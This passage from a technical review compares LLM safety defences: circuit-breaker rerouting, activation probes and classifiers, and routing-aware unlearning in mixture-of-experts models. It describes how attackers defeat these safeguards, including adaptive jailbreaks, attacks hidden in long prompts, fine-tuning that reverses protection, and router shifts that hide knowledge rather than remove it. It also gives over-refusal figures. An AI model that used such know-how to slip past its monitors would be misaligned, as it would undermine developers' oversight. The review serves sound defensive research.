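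This resembles an idea that Zou and colleagues left to future work, sending harmful states towards refusal. The refusal vector described earlier made Llama-3-8B refuse every harmless request, but HARC reduced Llama-3.1-8B's refusals on XSTest from 10.9% to 3.5%. The explicit penalty on harmless requests probably helps.

Neither successor removes the model's underlying ability to cause harm. Both teams found that further training on harmful material could undo the protection. This counts against the stronger reading of the 2024 argument, that circuit breakers remove a hazard from the model.

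### Larger dense models

Yousefpour and colleagues tried RepBend on Gemma2-2B and Qwen2.5-14B, changing only the learning rate and the number of training steps. Attack success on HarmBench fell by 43% on the smaller model and 56% on the larger. On a second safety test, the falls were 95% on the smaller model and 80% on the larger. Because the order reversed and the models come from different families, the results are little evidence about the effect of size. The researchers say their findings remain untested at greater scale.

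Chua and colleagues offer a better comparison because they trained a small and a large model from each of two families. The harmfulness score in the table below is a judge's average rating of replies under attack, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Chua and colleagues call this an attack success rate, but it isn't the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Model | Harmfulness, before and after HARC | Reduction | XSTest refusals, before and after | CoCoNot refusals, before and after |
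|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.430 → 0.092 | 79% | 10.9% → 3.5% | 7.4% → 8.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.618 → 0.064 | 90% | 4.8% → 6.5% | 2.0% → 7.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.632 → 0.133 | 79% | 9.1% → 2.6% | 9.4% → 4.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.523 → 0.148 | 72% | 0.4% → 3.5% | 2.7% → 14.8% |

The effect grew with model size in the Llama family and shrank in the Qwen family. With only two families and one run for each large model, the safest conclusion is that a roughly tenfold increase in size neither breaks the method nor reliably strengthens it. This is still the best evidence that the method scales, because larger models could well have stored harmfulness in a way these losses couldn't affect.

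The over-refusal figures are less reassuring. HARC mostly reduced refusals of harmless requests on the small models but increased them on both large ones. Chua and colleagues describe the large models' rates as close to the baseline. That seems generous for the 72B model, whose refusals on CoCoNot, a second over-refusal test, rose more than fivefold. One reason for the increases may be that the large models started with very low rates and had little room to improve. Average ability barely changed on the 70B model and fell by about one point on the 72B model. The 70B model's accuracy on GSM8K dropped from 93.2% to 89.6%, but that is nine questions out of 250 and could be chance.

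HARC also includes ordinary refusal training, so it tests the theory less cleanly than rerouting does. In an ablation on the two small models, Chua and colleagues removed the coupling losses and kept only the training on refusal text and the term that preserves normal output. On three attacks, this alone lowered the harmfulness score from 0.492 to 0.233 on Llama and from 0.631 to 0.400 on Qwen. Adding the coupling losses lowered it further, to 0.120 and 0.173. The coupling losses, which act on hidden states, therefore account for roughly a third of the improvement on Llama and half on Qwen. The paper doesn't report this breakdown for the large models.

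HARC provides a rule for choosing layers, which the original recipe lacks. It scores each layer by how distinct the directions for harmfulness and refusal are, and by how closely each direction in the request matches its counterpart in the reply. When Chua and colleagues plotted the scores against relative depth, the curves for the 8B and 70B Llama models were nearly the same, so they could use the same rule for both without retuning. The basic pattern of directions also appeared in Mistral, Phi-3 and Gemma-2 models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, which are dense like the Llama models, although harmfulness and refusal were less cleanly separated in the request in some families.

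The original rerouting loss has weaker support outside its first two models. Chua and colleagues used it to train only their two small models. On Llama-3.1-8B it lowered the harmfulness score from 0.430 to 0.120, close to HARC's result, but on Qwen-2.5-7B the score fell only from 0.632 to 0.509. They had already raised the strength of the loss from 10 to 32, trained for 500 steps instead of 150, used larger batches and tried a second pair of layers.

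Their version may understate what rerouting can do, because they had to reimplement the training code, took their harmful examples from WildJailbreak instead of Zou and colleagues' synthetic set, and were comparing it with a method of their own. Still, random misdirection also had little effect on Qwen2.5-7B in the unlearning experiments described earlier. That model is dense and about the same size as the ones in the 2024 paper, so scale and expert routing can't explain the difficulty. This suggests that how a model family represents harm can determine whether the original method works, even in a small, dense model.

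## The case for redesigning it and the case for replacing it

Rerouting's weak result on Qwen-2.5-7B could plausibly mean that the basic idea is sound but its implementation needs work. It could also mean that the idea itself is the problem, in which case developers might do better to monitor hidden states for warning signs without changing them.

### Redesigning the loss

Those who favour redesign accept much of the optimists' evidence. Harmful replies do seem to leave a recognisable pattern in the hidden states of both small and large dense models that a loss can act on. But the 2024 loss only pushes a model away from its original states, at two layers, on text from a fixed harmful set. That may have been enough for small chat models because their training could go wrong in few ways. On this view, frontier systems need new targets, new data and control of routing.

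The target matters more when the output is long, because a reasoning model might recover from a garbled paragraph and an agent might turn a garbled plan into a real command. A better loss would therefore send harmful states to a target that has a useful effect. One candidate is the refusal direction, as in HARC. Another is the representation of the end-of-text token, which would presumably make the model stop writing. Zou and colleagues left that option to future work.

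The data would have to change too. For function calls, Zou and colleagues kept the loss and its settings and added harmful and harmless calls to the two sets. A reasoning model would presumably need long traces added to both sets, including harmless ones that discuss dangerous subjects. SafeReAct, a later method, adapts representation-level training to reasoning models.

Routing is the most technical of the three changes. Training can change which experts the router picks, so it might lower the loss by sending harmful text to different experts while leaving those that hold the dangerous knowledge unchanged. A redesigned loss could keep the router's choices steady or act directly on the relevant experts. SEUF is an unlearning method built for mixture-of-experts models.

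If the recipe is at fault, the unchanged version should do worse on a mixture-of-experts model than on a comparable dense one, either by stopping less harm or by damaging more ordinary text. Controlling the routing should remove most of that shortfall, and removing the control should bring it back. In a reasoning model, training on a harmful set of finished answers should protect the final answer better than the reasoning trace. If carefully redesigned losses fail as badly as the original, the problem is probably more fundamental than the recipe.

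Redesign would give up part of the method's appeal, which was that trainers had to anticipate little. If every architecture needs its own loss term and every kind of output needs its own examples, developers will again have to anticipate a great deal.

Any redesign would keep the protection in the model's weights, so anyone who downloads an open-weight model would receive it, even if further training could undo it. This is an advantage over a separate monitor, which protects only people who choose to run it.

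### Harm that depends on who is asking

The argument for replacement starts from requests whose harm doesn't show in the text. Suppose two people send a model the same message asking it to find the security flaws in a program, but one wants to repair the program and the other wants to break into it. The model computes identical hidden states for both, so no loss on those states, however well designed, can distinguish the two requests.

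This is a common problem in computer security. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) studies cyber misuse of Google's Gemini models partly because harmful prompts in that area closely resemble valuable defensive requests. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the safeguards let users look for vulnerabilities in source code but not in compiled programs, where the search more often serves an attacker. Security professionals can apply for an exemption from some of the blocks.

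These rules change over time and differ between customers. Anthropic blocked searching source code for flaws on an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, but permitted it on Opus 5. With a separate monitor, a developer can adjust the rule or switch it off for a verified customer. A developer who had built the rule into the weights would have to retrain the model or serve a second version. Keeping the LoRA adapters separate would make that easier, but the developer would still be running two models that behave differently.

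If two users have different intentions but their conversations are identical, the model's hidden states are identical too, so a defense that relies on those states can't tell the users apart. This argument is weaker for context within the conversation, because the hidden state at each token depends on all the earlier tokens. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a test at Anthropic of how much that context matters. The team's older system used one classifier to judge requests and another to judge outputs in isolation. The team replaced both with a single classifier that reads each output together with its request.

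Paid testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts to break the older system and 2 in 226,000 attempts to break the new one. The rate roughly halved, although two cases are too few to estimate the change precisely. Context clearly helps a classifier, but the experiment doesn't show that hidden states lack that context. The researchers later added a probe on hidden states to the same system.

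Agents make the problem harder because a series of permitted actions can add up to something nobody permitted. OpenAI paused internal use of a long-running model after incidents with it, then rebuilt the safeguards around monitoring whole trajectories. OpenAI reasoned that a safety system has to assess what outcome a sequence of actions is working toward, as well as whether each action is allowed. Conversations that gradually turn harmful raise the same difficulty. A probe that judges one token at a time is also poorly suited to assessing where a sequence is heading, so the argument supports a monitor that reads the whole record more than it supports probes in general.

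### Probes compared with rerouting

In 2024, Zou and colleagues tested the alternative to their own method by training probes on the same harmful and retain sets that they used for rerouting. Some probes were linear, computing a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state. Others were multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), small neural networks that can detect more complicated patterns. The probe checked every token of the reply, and if any token's score crossed a threshold, the system stopped the model and substituted a refusal.

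To make the comparison fair, the researchers set the threshold so that the probes and the rerouted models rejected about the same share of harmless WildChat requests. The averages below cover five test conditions, including one without an attack, so they differ slightly from the earlier averages.

| Defence | Attack success, Mistral-7B | Attack success, Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training only | 80.6% | 32.6% |
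| Linear probe added | 19.0% | 9.0% |
| MLP probe added | 14.3% | 6.8% |
| Rerouting | 11.2% | 3.1% |

Rerouting did better on both averages. On Mistral, the MLP probe came close and beat rerouting in two of the five conditions, but on Llama-3 rerouting did better in all five. The probe achieved most of the reduction without changing the model's weights.

The test was easier for the probe because the attacker didn't know it existed and so didn't try to evade it, whereas in at least one condition the attacker had direct access to the rerouted model's internals. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that the probe's test was weaker and say that attackers can generally defeat probes easily.

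These probes were basic, though. Each read a single layer, and one stray token could stop a reply. When Cunningham and colleagues trained linear probes on Claude Sonnet 4, reading every layer cut attack success to about 1.4% on a fixed set of past attacks, and reading fewer layers was consistently worse. None of these studies compares a modern probe with rerouting on the same model against an attacker who knows about both. Zou and colleagues point out that the two can also be used together.

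### How a newer probe learns

A probe has to score a reply while the model is still writing it, but the training labels usually apply to whole exchanges. Suppose two exchanges share a harmless opening and only one turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe toward a 50% probability of harm throughout the opening, because the same words have both labels.

Cunningham and colleagues deal with this in two steps. They average the probe's scores over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd token can't raise an alarm. They then give each position t its own weight in the loss:

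weight of t = exp(z_t/τ) / sum of exp(z_s/τ) over all positions s

Here z_t is the averaged score, which is positive when the probe predicts harm, and τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest scores. The researchers set τ to 1. If an exchange had two positions, with scores of −2 and 2, their weights would be about 1.8% and 98.2%. The loss therefore barely penalises the probe for scoring the opening as harmless, as long as it detects the harm when it appears. In a harmless exchange, the same rule puts nearly all the weight on the most confident false alarm.

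Rerouting doesn't similarly discount the harmless tokens in a harmful passage, which could matter a lot in a long trace. But a redesigned rerouting loss could probably weight tokens in a similar way, so this isn't a lasting advantage of probes.

### What developers use at scale

Published accounts from 2026 suggest that large developers favour probes as the first stage of a larger system. Cunningham and colleagues built a version for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which a linear probe reads all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a separate language model trained as a classifier. The final decision combines both scores. When they ran the system on real traffic in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of it to the classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05% of all traffic for refusal.

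The main reason for this design is to save computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with four billion parameters. The two-stage system used about one-fortieth as much computation as running their earlier classifier on everything. Because the first stage only passes what it flags to the second, it can raise many false alarms without causing many refusals.

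The probe also tended to make different mistakes from the text classifiers, so combining it with a text classifier worked better than combining two text classifiers. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the finished system and found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. At the older system's rate, they would have found about four. The result is encouraging, but these counts of weaknesses are small, and the tests covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

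When the model runs, probes take less computation than separate classifiers but more than circuit breakers, because rerouting adds none. The practical advantage of probes over rerouting is that the model's own behavior stays the same until the monitor is triggered. A developer can change the monitor without rechecking whether the model still writes good code or answers medical questions properly.

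Google has reached a similar design. Kramár and colleagues report that their work informed the probes now running in user-facing versions of Gemini. Their best probes made about as few errors as a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending the least certain 8% of cases to Flash reduced the errors further, although these estimates are very uncertain.

Developers now apply the approach to longer agentic tasks. Anthropic uses a probe followed by a classifier against cyber misuse of Claude Opus 5, with training data weighted toward long-running agentic work. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI's classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every token it writes and refer anomalies to automated investigators. The investigators then check the model's reasoning and tool use for problems such as data theft or attempts to get around safeguards.

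Probes have serious weaknesses of their own, some of them relevant to agents. Kramár and colleagues found that a standard design trained on short prompts missed 88% of attacks placed in very long ones. Training on long prompts solved this but cost 22 times as much. A new design trained only on short prompts missed 3%, but it missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten to avoid detection, compared with 21% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The study covered only inputs to the model, so it doesn't show how well such probes would monitor an agent's own actions.

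These accounts show what developers find practical, but none compares how well probes and a well-designed circuit breaker protect a frontier model.

### Raising the cost of an attack

Adaptive evaluations, in which attackers tailor their methods to a known defence, are harsher than most of the tests above. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) reported a 100% attack success rate against circuit breakers on HarmBench. This is further evidence against the claim that rerouting removes a model's ability to produce harmful output. It doesn't settle the case for replacement, because text filters also did badly in the evaluation and activation probes weren't tested.

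Optimists can reply that a defence is still worth having if it makes attacks harder. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with ample computing power and asked whether each defence could hold, not how much effort it took to defeat. They accept that imperfect detectors are useful in practice against unsophisticated attackers, and the same could be true of circuit breakers.

Cunningham and colleagues give some idea of how much effort an attack can take. Against their older system, testers found four methods that worked on all eight target questions, after an average of 27 hours each. Against the classifier that read requests and outputs together, they found one, which took 100 hours. An attack can also make the model less useful to the attacker. Two methods of evading the older kind of classifier lowered Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% with one method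 and 49% with the other.

This reply is stronger for models that people use through a developer's service, because the developer can notice repeated attempts and close the account. Someone who has downloaded a model can try as often as they like in private, then share whatever works. Making attacks take more effort is therefore least useful for open-weight models, where circuit breakers also have their clearest advantage over a monitor.

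### Where the views part

If the optimists are right, rerouting should work on a mixture-of-experts model without being adapted. Advocates of redesign expect training to change which experts the router selects and so weaken the protection. Probes avoid that risk because they don't change the router, but they still have to detect harm in states that different experts helped to produce.

A circuit breaker trained on finished answers will work inside a reasoning trace only if harmful reasoning is similar enough to a harmful answer. Advocates of redesign would add reasoning traces to the training data. Those who prefer monitoring worry that disrupting the trace will damage useful reasoning, so they would rather read the trace and stop the model when necessary.

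The optimistic view assumes that a harmful tool call produces a distinctive hidden state even when the command looks ordinary. Redesign might help if the surrounding conversation shows that the call is harmful and the training data includes that context. If the harm appears only across many steps, or depends on facts outside the conversation, developers will need a method that evaluates the whole trajectory.

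Outside researchers can retrain open-weight models but not the closed models behind the leading commercial services, so optimists and advocates of redesign have to assume that results on open models carry over to closed ones. Advocates of monitoring rely less on that assumption, but most of the evidence for production probes comes from the companies that run them, and outsiders have less opportunity to check it.

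## Why mixture-of-experts routing can defeat a representation loss

Advocates of redesign worry that training an MoE model could lower a representation loss by changing which experts the router selects, without removing the knowledge stored in the original experts. The research on this problem comes from unlearning and covers misdirection but not rerouting.

### The layer formula and the shortcut

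In each layer of a dense model, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a block called an MLP processes each token separately. An MoE model replaces the single MLP with many experts. The router gives every expert a score and converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The layer then uses only the k experts with the largest weights:

h = u + sum of gᵢEᵢ(u) over the k chosen experts

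Here u is the token's state after attention, Eᵢ(u) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ is that expert's gate weight. Some models rescale the k chosen weights so they add up to 1. DeepSeek-V2-Lite routes each token to 6 of 64 experts, and Qwen3-30B-A3B routes each token to 8 of 128.

Suppose a layer has three experts and uses one per token. A hazardous token enters the layer as (1, 1), and the router gives experts A, B and C weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Expert A outputs (4, 6), so the layer's output is (1, 1) + 0.5 × (4, 6) = (3, 4). Training then adjusts the router so that A gets 0.4 and B gets 0.5. Expert B outputs (6, −8) for this token, so the layer's output becomes (1, 1) + 0.5 × (6, −8) = (4, −3), which is at a right angle to the original state. The rerouting loss has fallen from 1 to 0 although no expert has changed. Expert A would still output (4, 6), so routing the token back to A at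 its old weight would restore the original state.

*SEUF* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls such a change in the router's choices "expert selection shift" and argues that it also damages the model's general ability. Once expert B receives the hazardous tokens, training starts to alter B, which may hold no dangerous knowledge and may be needed for other tasks.

It seems easy for training to lower a representation loss by changing the routers. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *GRIP* that one small matrix, the router, controls the choice among all of a layer's experts. They found that the gradients, which set how strongly each training step changes the weights, were larger for the routers than for the experts.

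### Unlearning on MoE models

Zhuang and colleagues applied four unlearning methods to two MoE models, Qwen1.5-MoE (14.3 billion parameters, 2.7 billion active per token) and DeepSeek-V2-Lite (16 billion parameters, 2.4 billion active per token). Gradient ascent trains the model to give hazardous text a lower probability. Gradient difference does the same but adds ordinary training on a retain set. Negative preference optimization (NPO) is a gentler variant of gradient ascent that levels off once the text is unlikely enough. RMU, the fourth method, is the only one with a loss on hidden states.

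The researchers measured forgetting with the multiple-choice cyber questions in the WMDP benchmark, where guessing gives 25%, and general knowledge with MMLU. RMU reduced Qwen's accuracy on the cyber questions from 41.9% to 26.1%, but it also reduced Qwen's MMLU score from 59.8% to 35.6%. On DeepSeek, the cyber score fell from 38.0% to 25.3% and the MMLU score from 55.5% to 45.4%. Two dense models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, generally forgot more of the cyber knowledge and lost less general knowledge.

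In tests on a second benchmark, which measures whether a model can forget facts about 100 real people, RMU reduced Qwen's MMLU score to 24.2%, no better than guessing, but DeepSeek still scored 51.1%. Some of the damage may come from poor settings. RMU had failed to unlearn on either model with its published settings for MoE models, so the researchers chose new ones, with a random target vector ten times as long for DeepSeek as for Qwen. They also ran each experiment only once.

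Gradient ascent showed the shortcut most clearly. When Zhuang and colleagues used it to train only Qwen's routers, the model's accuracy on the cyber questions fell to 25.3%. The experts' weights were unchanged, so whatever knowledge they held was still there. But the MMLU score also fell, to 29.8%, so the change had disrupted the model as a whole.

### How far the expert choices move

Zhuang and colleagues tracked how many of the original expert choices on hazardous text survived during gradient ascent. That number fell steadily as training went on, and the forget loss also fell. They present this as a curve and did not repeat the measurement for RMU.

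Zhu and colleagues supply figures for RMU, though on retained text. Their measure, routing stability, compares the experts chosen for the same token before and after training:

routing stability = experts chosen both times / experts chosen at least once

If a model uses eight experts per token and training replaces three of them, five experts appear in both the old and new lists and eleven appear in at least one, so the stability is 5/11, or 0.45. After RMU on Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average stability was 0.43. RMU had therefore replaced roughly three of the eight experts the model usually used in each layer for ordinary text, although its retain loss is meant to keep the model's processing of such text unchanged.

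Zhuang and colleagues found that freezing the routers did not stop the shift, because a router's choice depends on the state it receives as well as on its own weights. In the three-expert example, suppose A's score is the first number in u plus twice the second, and B's is twice the first number plus 0.8 times the second. For u = (1, 1), the scores are 3.0 and 2.8, so the router picks A. If training an earlier layer changes u to (1.2, 0.9), the scores become 3.0 and 3.12, and the frozen router picks B.

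Zhu and colleagues confirmed this with RMU. Freezing the routers raised stability only from 0.43 to 0.57, and the MMLU score fell slightly, from 35% to 32%. The original model scored about 70%.

They also tested whether knowledge survived in the experts that the router had stopped using. For hazardous questions whose routing had changed, they made the unlearned model use the experts it had originally chosen. Accuracy rose from 26% to 37%, so the routing shift had hidden some knowledge that training hadn't removed. The shift probably doesn't account for all of the forgetting. The older and smaller Qwen1.5-MoE scored 41.9% before unlearning, and Qwen3-30B-A3B presumably started higher, so 37% is likely an incomplete recovery.

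### Choosing an expert and anchoring the router

SEUF (Selected-Expert Unlearning Framework) is designed to keep hazardous text on the experts that originally handled it. It is based on the observation that the router distributes text on a narrow topic unevenly across experts. In DeepSeek, about 6 to 9 of the 64 experts in each layer handled most of the tokens from the hazardous set.

The trainer first runs a sample of that set through the model, with 100,000 tokens being enough for a stable ranking. Each expert's affinity score is its average gate weight over the sample, counting zero whenever the router doesn't choose it. The trainer selects the expert with the highest score and freezes everything except that expert and its router, which leaves 0.06% of Qwen's or DeepSeek's parameters trainable. Any unlearning loss can then be used, together with an extra term that anchors the router:

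anchor loss = ‖g − a‖²

Here g lists the gate weights, with zeros for experts the router didn't choose, and a has a 1 for the target expert and 0 for the others. In the earlier example, if A is the target, g starts as (0.5, 0, 0) and the anchor loss is 0.25. Switching to B changes g to (0, 0.5, 0) and raises the loss to 1.25, so the anchor loss penalizes the shortcut.

On Qwen1.5-MoE, SEUF preserved much more general knowledge with about the same amount of forgetting, or more:

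| Unlearning method | Cyber questions correct, without and with SEUF | MMLU, without and with SEUF |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 29.5% → 29.9% | 33.9% → 50.1% |
| Gradient difference | 29.6% → 24.5% | 29.7% → 53.0% |
| NPO | 34.5% → 32.0% | 46.1% → 54.7% |
| RMU | 26.1% → 25.4% | 35.6% → 53.5% |

Adding SEUF to RMU on DeepSeek raised the MMLU score from 45.4% to 54.2%, but accuracy on the cyber questions also rose, from 25.3% to 28.6%.

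The anchor may contribute little to these gains. The one ablation used gradient ascent on DeepSeek to remove facts about people. The MMLU score was 51.95% with ordinary gradient ascent, 54.35% when training was restricted to one expert, and 54.85% when the anchor was added, and the model forgot equally well with and without the anchor. Ordinary gradient ascent did little damage in this setting, so the anchor had little to prevent, but most of the small improvement still came from restricting training to one expert.

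It is also unclear whether SEUF works by removing knowledge from the expert that holds it. When Zhuang and colleagues applied RMU to a random expert in Qwen, accuracy on the cyber questions fell only to 35.1%, which supports choosing the expert carefully. In DeepSeek, though, applying it to a random expert lowered accuracy to 27.2%, slightly below the 28.6% for the chosen expert. Altering almost any expert might disrupt the layers above it, so a low score doesn't establish that the altered expert held the knowledge.

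### One expert or many

Zhuang and colleagues found that training a single expert worked best. With gradient ascent on DeepSeek, at about the same level of forgetting, the MMLU score was 51.0% after training one expert, 46.5% after six in the same layer and 25.7% after six spread across layers. They suggest that changes to experts in different layers compound.

Zhu and colleagues object that this leaves hazardous knowledge in the experts SEUF doesn't touch. Their method, GRIP, lets training change every expert but limits how the routers can change. For each retained token, training can't change the router's scores for the experts the token originally used. It can change the other experts' scores, as long as none rises enough to displace one of the original experts. GRIP enforces these rules on small batches of retained text, so it keeps routing nearly constant but doesn't guarantee that routing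 won't change.

To separate the effect of controlling the router from that of training more experts, they tested all four combinations with RMU on Qwen3-30B-A3B. In the table, a soft penalty discourages routing changes and a hard constraint blocks them. The last column gives the percentage-point rise in accuracy on hazardous questions when the model used its original expert choices.

| Router control | Experts trained | Routing stability | MMLU | Knowledge recovered |
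|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft penalty (SEUF) | One | 0.89 | 58% | 8 |
| Soft penalty | All | 0.88 | 47% | 7 |
| Hard constraint | One | 0.96 | 60% | 7 |
| Hard constraint (GRIP) | All | 0.96 | 65% | 3 |

Training all the experts hurt under the soft penalty but helped under the hard constraint. This may explain why Zhuang and colleagues, who used only a soft anchor, found it best to train only one. The comparison may not be exact, because Zhu and colleagues describe SEUF's penalty as acting on the router's weights, while the original paper applies it to the router's output.

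Much of the loss of general ability seems to come from ordinary text, not just hazardous text, reaching the wrong experts. In a further ablation, Zhu and colleagues found that constraining the routing of hazardous text alone raised the MMLU score only from 35% to 41%, while constraining the routing of retained ordinary text raised it to 65%.

### A different diagnosis

Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, locate the problem in the retain loss. A retained token protects only the experts it passes through. If hazardous text uses an expert heavily and retained text rarely does, training pushes that expert to forget with little to hold the rest of its knowledge in place. For gradient difference, the gradient at a given expert is

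−p_f × average forget gradient + λ × p_r × average retain gradient

where p_f and p_r are the shares of hazardous and retained tokens that use the expert, and λ is the overall weight on the retain loss. Suppose an expert handles 40% of hazardous tokens and 5% of retained ones. If λ is 1 and the two average gradients are equally large, the push to forget is eight times as strong as the protection. Raising λ to 8 would balance this expert, but it would make experts that already handle plenty of retained text much harder to change.

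The TRACE method gives extra weight to the retained tokens that use the neglected experts. In this example, a weight of 8 on those tokens would raise the expert's effective share from 5% to 40%. TRACE uses a standard statistical outlier test to select every expert with unusually high use on hazardous text. It freezes the rest of the model and has no router anchor.

On Qwen1.5-MoE, TRACE kept an MMLU score of 58.2%, compared with 49.2% for SEUF. Their accuracy on the hazardous questions, averaged over biology and cybersecurity, was similar, at 27.1% for TRACE and 26.1% for SEUF. On DeepSeek, TRACE scored 55.4% on MMLU, compared with 45.5% for SEUF, and also removed more of the hazardous knowledge. These results are evidence against the idea that targeting one expert is always best.

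The results give weaker support to the diagnosis. Choosing the experts, without reweighting any retained text, raised Qwen's MMLU score to 57.3%, from 23.0% under gradient difference. Reweighting then added less than one point on Qwen and about two on DeepSeek. Reweighting helped more when Qwen3-30B-A3B had to forget the text of the Harry Potter books. There, the model's score on related knowledge it was supposed to keep rose from 55.2 to 66.0. This was higher than the original model's 62.5 because training on the retain set had also taught the model new facts.

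Xie and colleagues obtained results comparable to TRACE's with ordinary gradient difference, using harmless biology and cybersecurity text as the retain set because it shares more experts with the hazardous text. In the dense-model experiments described earlier, retain text close to the hazardous subject tended to bring back the forgotten knowledge, but an MoE model may need such text more to protect its specialised experts. Xie and colleagues didn't test RMU or any other loss on hidden states, so the best retain set for representation-level training could be different.

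### What follows for rerouting

None of these papers tested representation rerouting, and no one seems to have published a direct test of it on an MoE model. Zou, Yousefpour, Chua and their respective colleagues all used dense models in their tests. The argument below is an inference from how the losses work.

An orthogonality loss should allow the same shortcut, as the three-expert example illustrates. It may even make the shortcut easier, because any state at a right angle to the original satisfies it. RMU requires the state to reach one distant point. The existing experts are unlikely to produce that point by chance, so training has to change some weights to reach it, although rerouting among those experts could move the state part of the way.

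Changing the routing alone probably couldn't reduce the rerouting loss to zero. The layer adds the experts' output to u, so u remains part of the new state whichever experts the router picks. Suppose u and the experts' combined output are equally long and at right angles. If the router replaces all the experts with others whose combined output is just as long and at right angles to both, the cosine between the new and old states is 0.5. The rerouting loss would fall by half, and training would have to change other weights to remove the rest. Changes in earlier layers would also alter u, so the loss could fall further in a real model.

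Rerouting's retain loss offers little reassurance about ordinary text, because it measures the distance between the new and original states, as RMU's does, and RMU still replaced about three experts in eight. The imbalance that Xie and colleagues describe could also arise. Harmful training examples about chemical weapons would presumably rely on experts that everyday conversation seldom uses, so a retain set of everyday conversation would do little to protect legitimate chemistry.

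The shortcut may matter less for a circuit breaker than for unlearning, which fails if the knowledge survives. A circuit breaker only has to make the harmful answer break down, and a router that reliably sends harmful text to unsuitable experts could do that. But the routing may not be reliable, because a small difference between two scores can determine which expert the router selects. Zhu and colleagues found that prompt attacks recovered 11.5 percentage points of accuracy on hazardous questions after ordinary RMU on the MoE model, 4.5 after GRIP and 2.5 on a dense model. The dense model wasn't a matched counterpart, but the larger recovery on the MoE model would be expected if routing made the protection more fragile.

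### Where the adapters go

When Chua and colleagues retrained circuit breakers on two dense models, they placed LoRA adapters on all the attention and MLP matrices, much as the original recipe did. Neither recipe specifies where to place adapters in an MoE model, which has a large set of experts and a router in place of the MLP.

Adapters on attention would affect every token but leave the experts' weights unchanged. Any protection would therefore have to come from changing the experts' inputs, which would also change the routers' choices. This might still stop harmful answers, but it couldn't remove knowledge stored in the experts.

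Adapters on the experts act closer to that knowledge, but each one learns only from the tokens routed to it. Covering all of Qwen3-30B-A3B would take adapters on 6,144 experts, each of which would receive one token in sixteen if the router spread them evenly. The router spreads text on a narrow topic much less evenly, so in a training run as short as the original 150 steps, many experts might receive almost no harmful text and remain nearly unchanged. That would matter if a new prompt later led the router to send harmful text to them.

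Leaving adapters off the router seems a sensible default, because an adapter there gives training direct access to the shortcut. But freezing the routers prevented about a quarter of RMU's loss of routing stability on ordinary text, which suggests that this precaution would be only partial.

Experiments with gradient ascent also suggest that choosing which parameters to train won't solve the problem by itself. Zhuang and colleagues trained only the experts, only the routers, or both, and Qwen's MMLU score ended between 29.8% and 33.9% each time. LoRA adapters throughout the model did worse, at 26.9%. On Mixtral-8x7B, an MoE model with 45 billion parameters, the adapters reduced the score from 68.9% to 26.0%, while SEUF kept it at 63.6% with about the same amount of forgetting. Gradient ascent has no retain loss, so rerouting with the same adapters would probably do less damage, but a developer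 couldn't assume that the loss of ability would be as small as it is in dense models.

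## Safety training that takes routing into account

Research on training MoE models to refuse is closer to the purpose of circuit breakers than unlearning research is, and some of it controls routing directly. *SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies which find that refusal in MoE models depends on a few experts and routers, and that removing them leaves accuracy largely intact. Training could therefore make a model look safe by routing harmful requests to experts that already refuse, and later fine-tuning could make it unsafe again by routing those requests to other experts.

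### How routing-aware safety alignment works

*Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "alignment shortcut" for training that teaches the router to avoid unsafe experts without correcting those experts. This is expert selection shift in a new setting. The paper's method, RASA, tries to prevent the shortcut by training the experts and the routers in turn.

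The trainer starts with pairs of prompts that make the same harmful request. Each pair has a plain version, which the model refuses, and an adversarial version, which it answers. Before each round of training, the trainer reruns every pair and discards any that no longer produce these results.

The trainer then calculates a score for every expert:

activation gap = share of adversarial prompts that activate the expert − share of refused prompts that activate it

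If the router uses an expert for 60% of the adversarial prompts and 20% of the refused ones, the gap is 0.4. An expert that the router uses for 90% of each has a gap of 0, however much the model relies on it. RASA selects the experts with the largest gaps for repair. In OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model with 64 experts in each of its 16 layers, it picks 128 of the 1,024 experts for each batch.

The trainer then freezes the routers and all the other experts and fine-tunes the selected experts to refuse the adversarial prompts. A separate language model writes the refusals in varied wording so that the experts don't just learn a stock phrase. The fine-tuning uses the ordinary loss on output text.

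Finally, the trainer freezes the experts and adjusts the routers, so that adversarial prompts take the same routes as refused ones. The loss at each layer is

router loss = sum of pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) over all experts

Here pᵢ is the router's average weight for expert i on the refused prompts, and qᵢ is its average weight on the adversarial prompts. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of weights match. If p is (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), the loss is 0.02 when q is (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) and 0.64 when q is (0.1, 0.4, 0.5).

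As in the unlearning experiments, freezing the routers isn't enough to keep the routes from changing. Liang and colleagues add that the repair can miss some unsafe experts, which a new adversarial prompt might still reach. They alternate the two steps for three rounds.

### Results on three models

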